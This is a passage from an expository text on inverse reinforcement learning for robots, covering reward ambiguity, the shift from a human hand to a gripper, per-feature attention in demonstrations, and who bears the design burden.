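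Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones. This excludes the zero reward, but in the cup example it would also favour reward 2 over reward 1, whether or not the person cared about the plate.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Some of it is harmless. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

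R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt, the added terms are

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The total for every attempt from the same start shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. No video can show whether the person had R or R′ in mind, but the robot would behave the same way under both.

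Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test, under which ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Most of the data sources they studied pass this test when the robot acts optimally in the environment the data came from.

The ambiguity can matter once the environment changes. Suppose that when a person lets go of a cup, it stays upright 90% of the time, but when a gripper lets go, it stays upright only half the time. These two invented rewards agree about the person and disagree about the gripper:

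| | Cup upright | Cup tipped over | Average for the hand | Average for the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reward B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2 |

If holding on to the cup is worth 0.4 under both reward A and reward B, either reward explains why the person lets go. The robot, with its gripper, should hold on under A and let go under B. The person's choices between holding on and letting go can't rule out B, even though it is absurd to favour tipped cups.

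Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version. For many kinds of data, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever actions have different effects in the two environments. Their proof requires the reward to depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. They apply the result to robots that train in a simulator and then work in the real world, but a human hand and a gripper can differ in the same way. In practice, the designer's assumptions or the network's earlier training rule out reward B.

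Combining sources can reduce the ambiguity if each settles something the other leaves open, as adding the word "upright" to a drawing might. However, Skalse and colleagues found that most of the data sources they studied leave similar things open within a single environment, and they expect data from several environments to help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for one standard model of the demonstrator, data from sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. This is a good reason to film a task in several kitchens instead of many times in one.

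### Features that people neglect

The formula has a single β, so it assumes that people are equally careful about everything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. A robot that learns from these demonstrations may conclude that the laptop doesn't matter.

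Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own β. The probability of a movement τ is then

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

where φᵢ(τ) measures feature i over the movement, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability. A person who cares a lot about the laptop but pays it no attention therefore produces the same data as one who doesn't care about it at all.

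Their robot resolves this by asking for new demonstrations. It first measures how much each feature varies across the existing ones, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It compares this variation with simulated examples, and a language model filters out features that probably don't matter for the task. The robot then says which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and gives that feature more weight when it learns from the new demonstrations.

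In simulation, this usually recovered the reward better than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then tested the question on 12 people, who guided a physical arm by hand. The table shows the average change in the true reward of the robot's preferred movements, as a fraction of the full range.

| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Change |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
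| Showed the movement it had learned | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The changes are small, and only the last row used the extra weighting. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three cases, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Without the weighting, naming the feature gave a change of −0.017, about the same as the alternatives. The benefit seems to depend on the weighting, which is justified only when the robot has directed the person's attention. People did report concentrating on the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot move often misjudged what it had got wrong.

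The study also didn't test how well the robot would find the right feature from real people's demonstrations, because the researchers always named that feature. They told every participant that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop.

A robot can't use variation between videos to infer what people care about if it has only one video. Variation can also mislead the robot when the researchers arrange the scene. In the egg videos, each colour always had the same side, so a robot using this method might conclude that people care about the side.

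### Less design, or design in a different place

Supporters of these sources can argue that they spare the user work. The people who marked a floor for mopping didn't have to define a clean floor, and someone who films a task doesn't need to know what β is. A hand-written reward isn't a safe standard for comparison either. Jeon and colleagues treat it as one more choice, in which the designer picks a formula that works in the scenes they have tested. The formula therefore depends on a match between those scenes and the user's home.

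The opposing view is that someone still designs the goal by designing the mapping from the source to the robot, which includes picking the choice set and the grounding function. Kareer and colleagues decided which parts of the hand would count as a gripper, and Merker and colleagues chose the four features and wrote a formula for each. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

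Training data can replace some of this design. Entangle's underlying model scored zero on all six physical tasks before it trained on any matched pairs of human and robot videos. It averaged 40.8 out of 100 after training on a tenth of the pairs and 83.5 after training on all of them. A small share was enough for goals such as the order of the blocks, but wringing a towel or following a set route took at least half. Xiang and colleagues still had to decide what counted as a match when they built the pairs.

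Much of the disagreement arises because these sources usually save users work but give developers more. That is worthwhile if one mapping serves many tasks, but the evidence that it can is mixed. Kareer and colleagues used the same simple mapping for all four of their tasks, while Park, Jung and colleagues had to design an extra alignment step for a robot hand with fingers. Xiang and colleagues have tested Entangle on only one physical robot.

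A programmer can find and correct a mistake in a reward formula by reading it, but a user whose robot keeps putting cups beside plates sees only the video they filmed and can't tell that a designer assumed there were two places to choose from.
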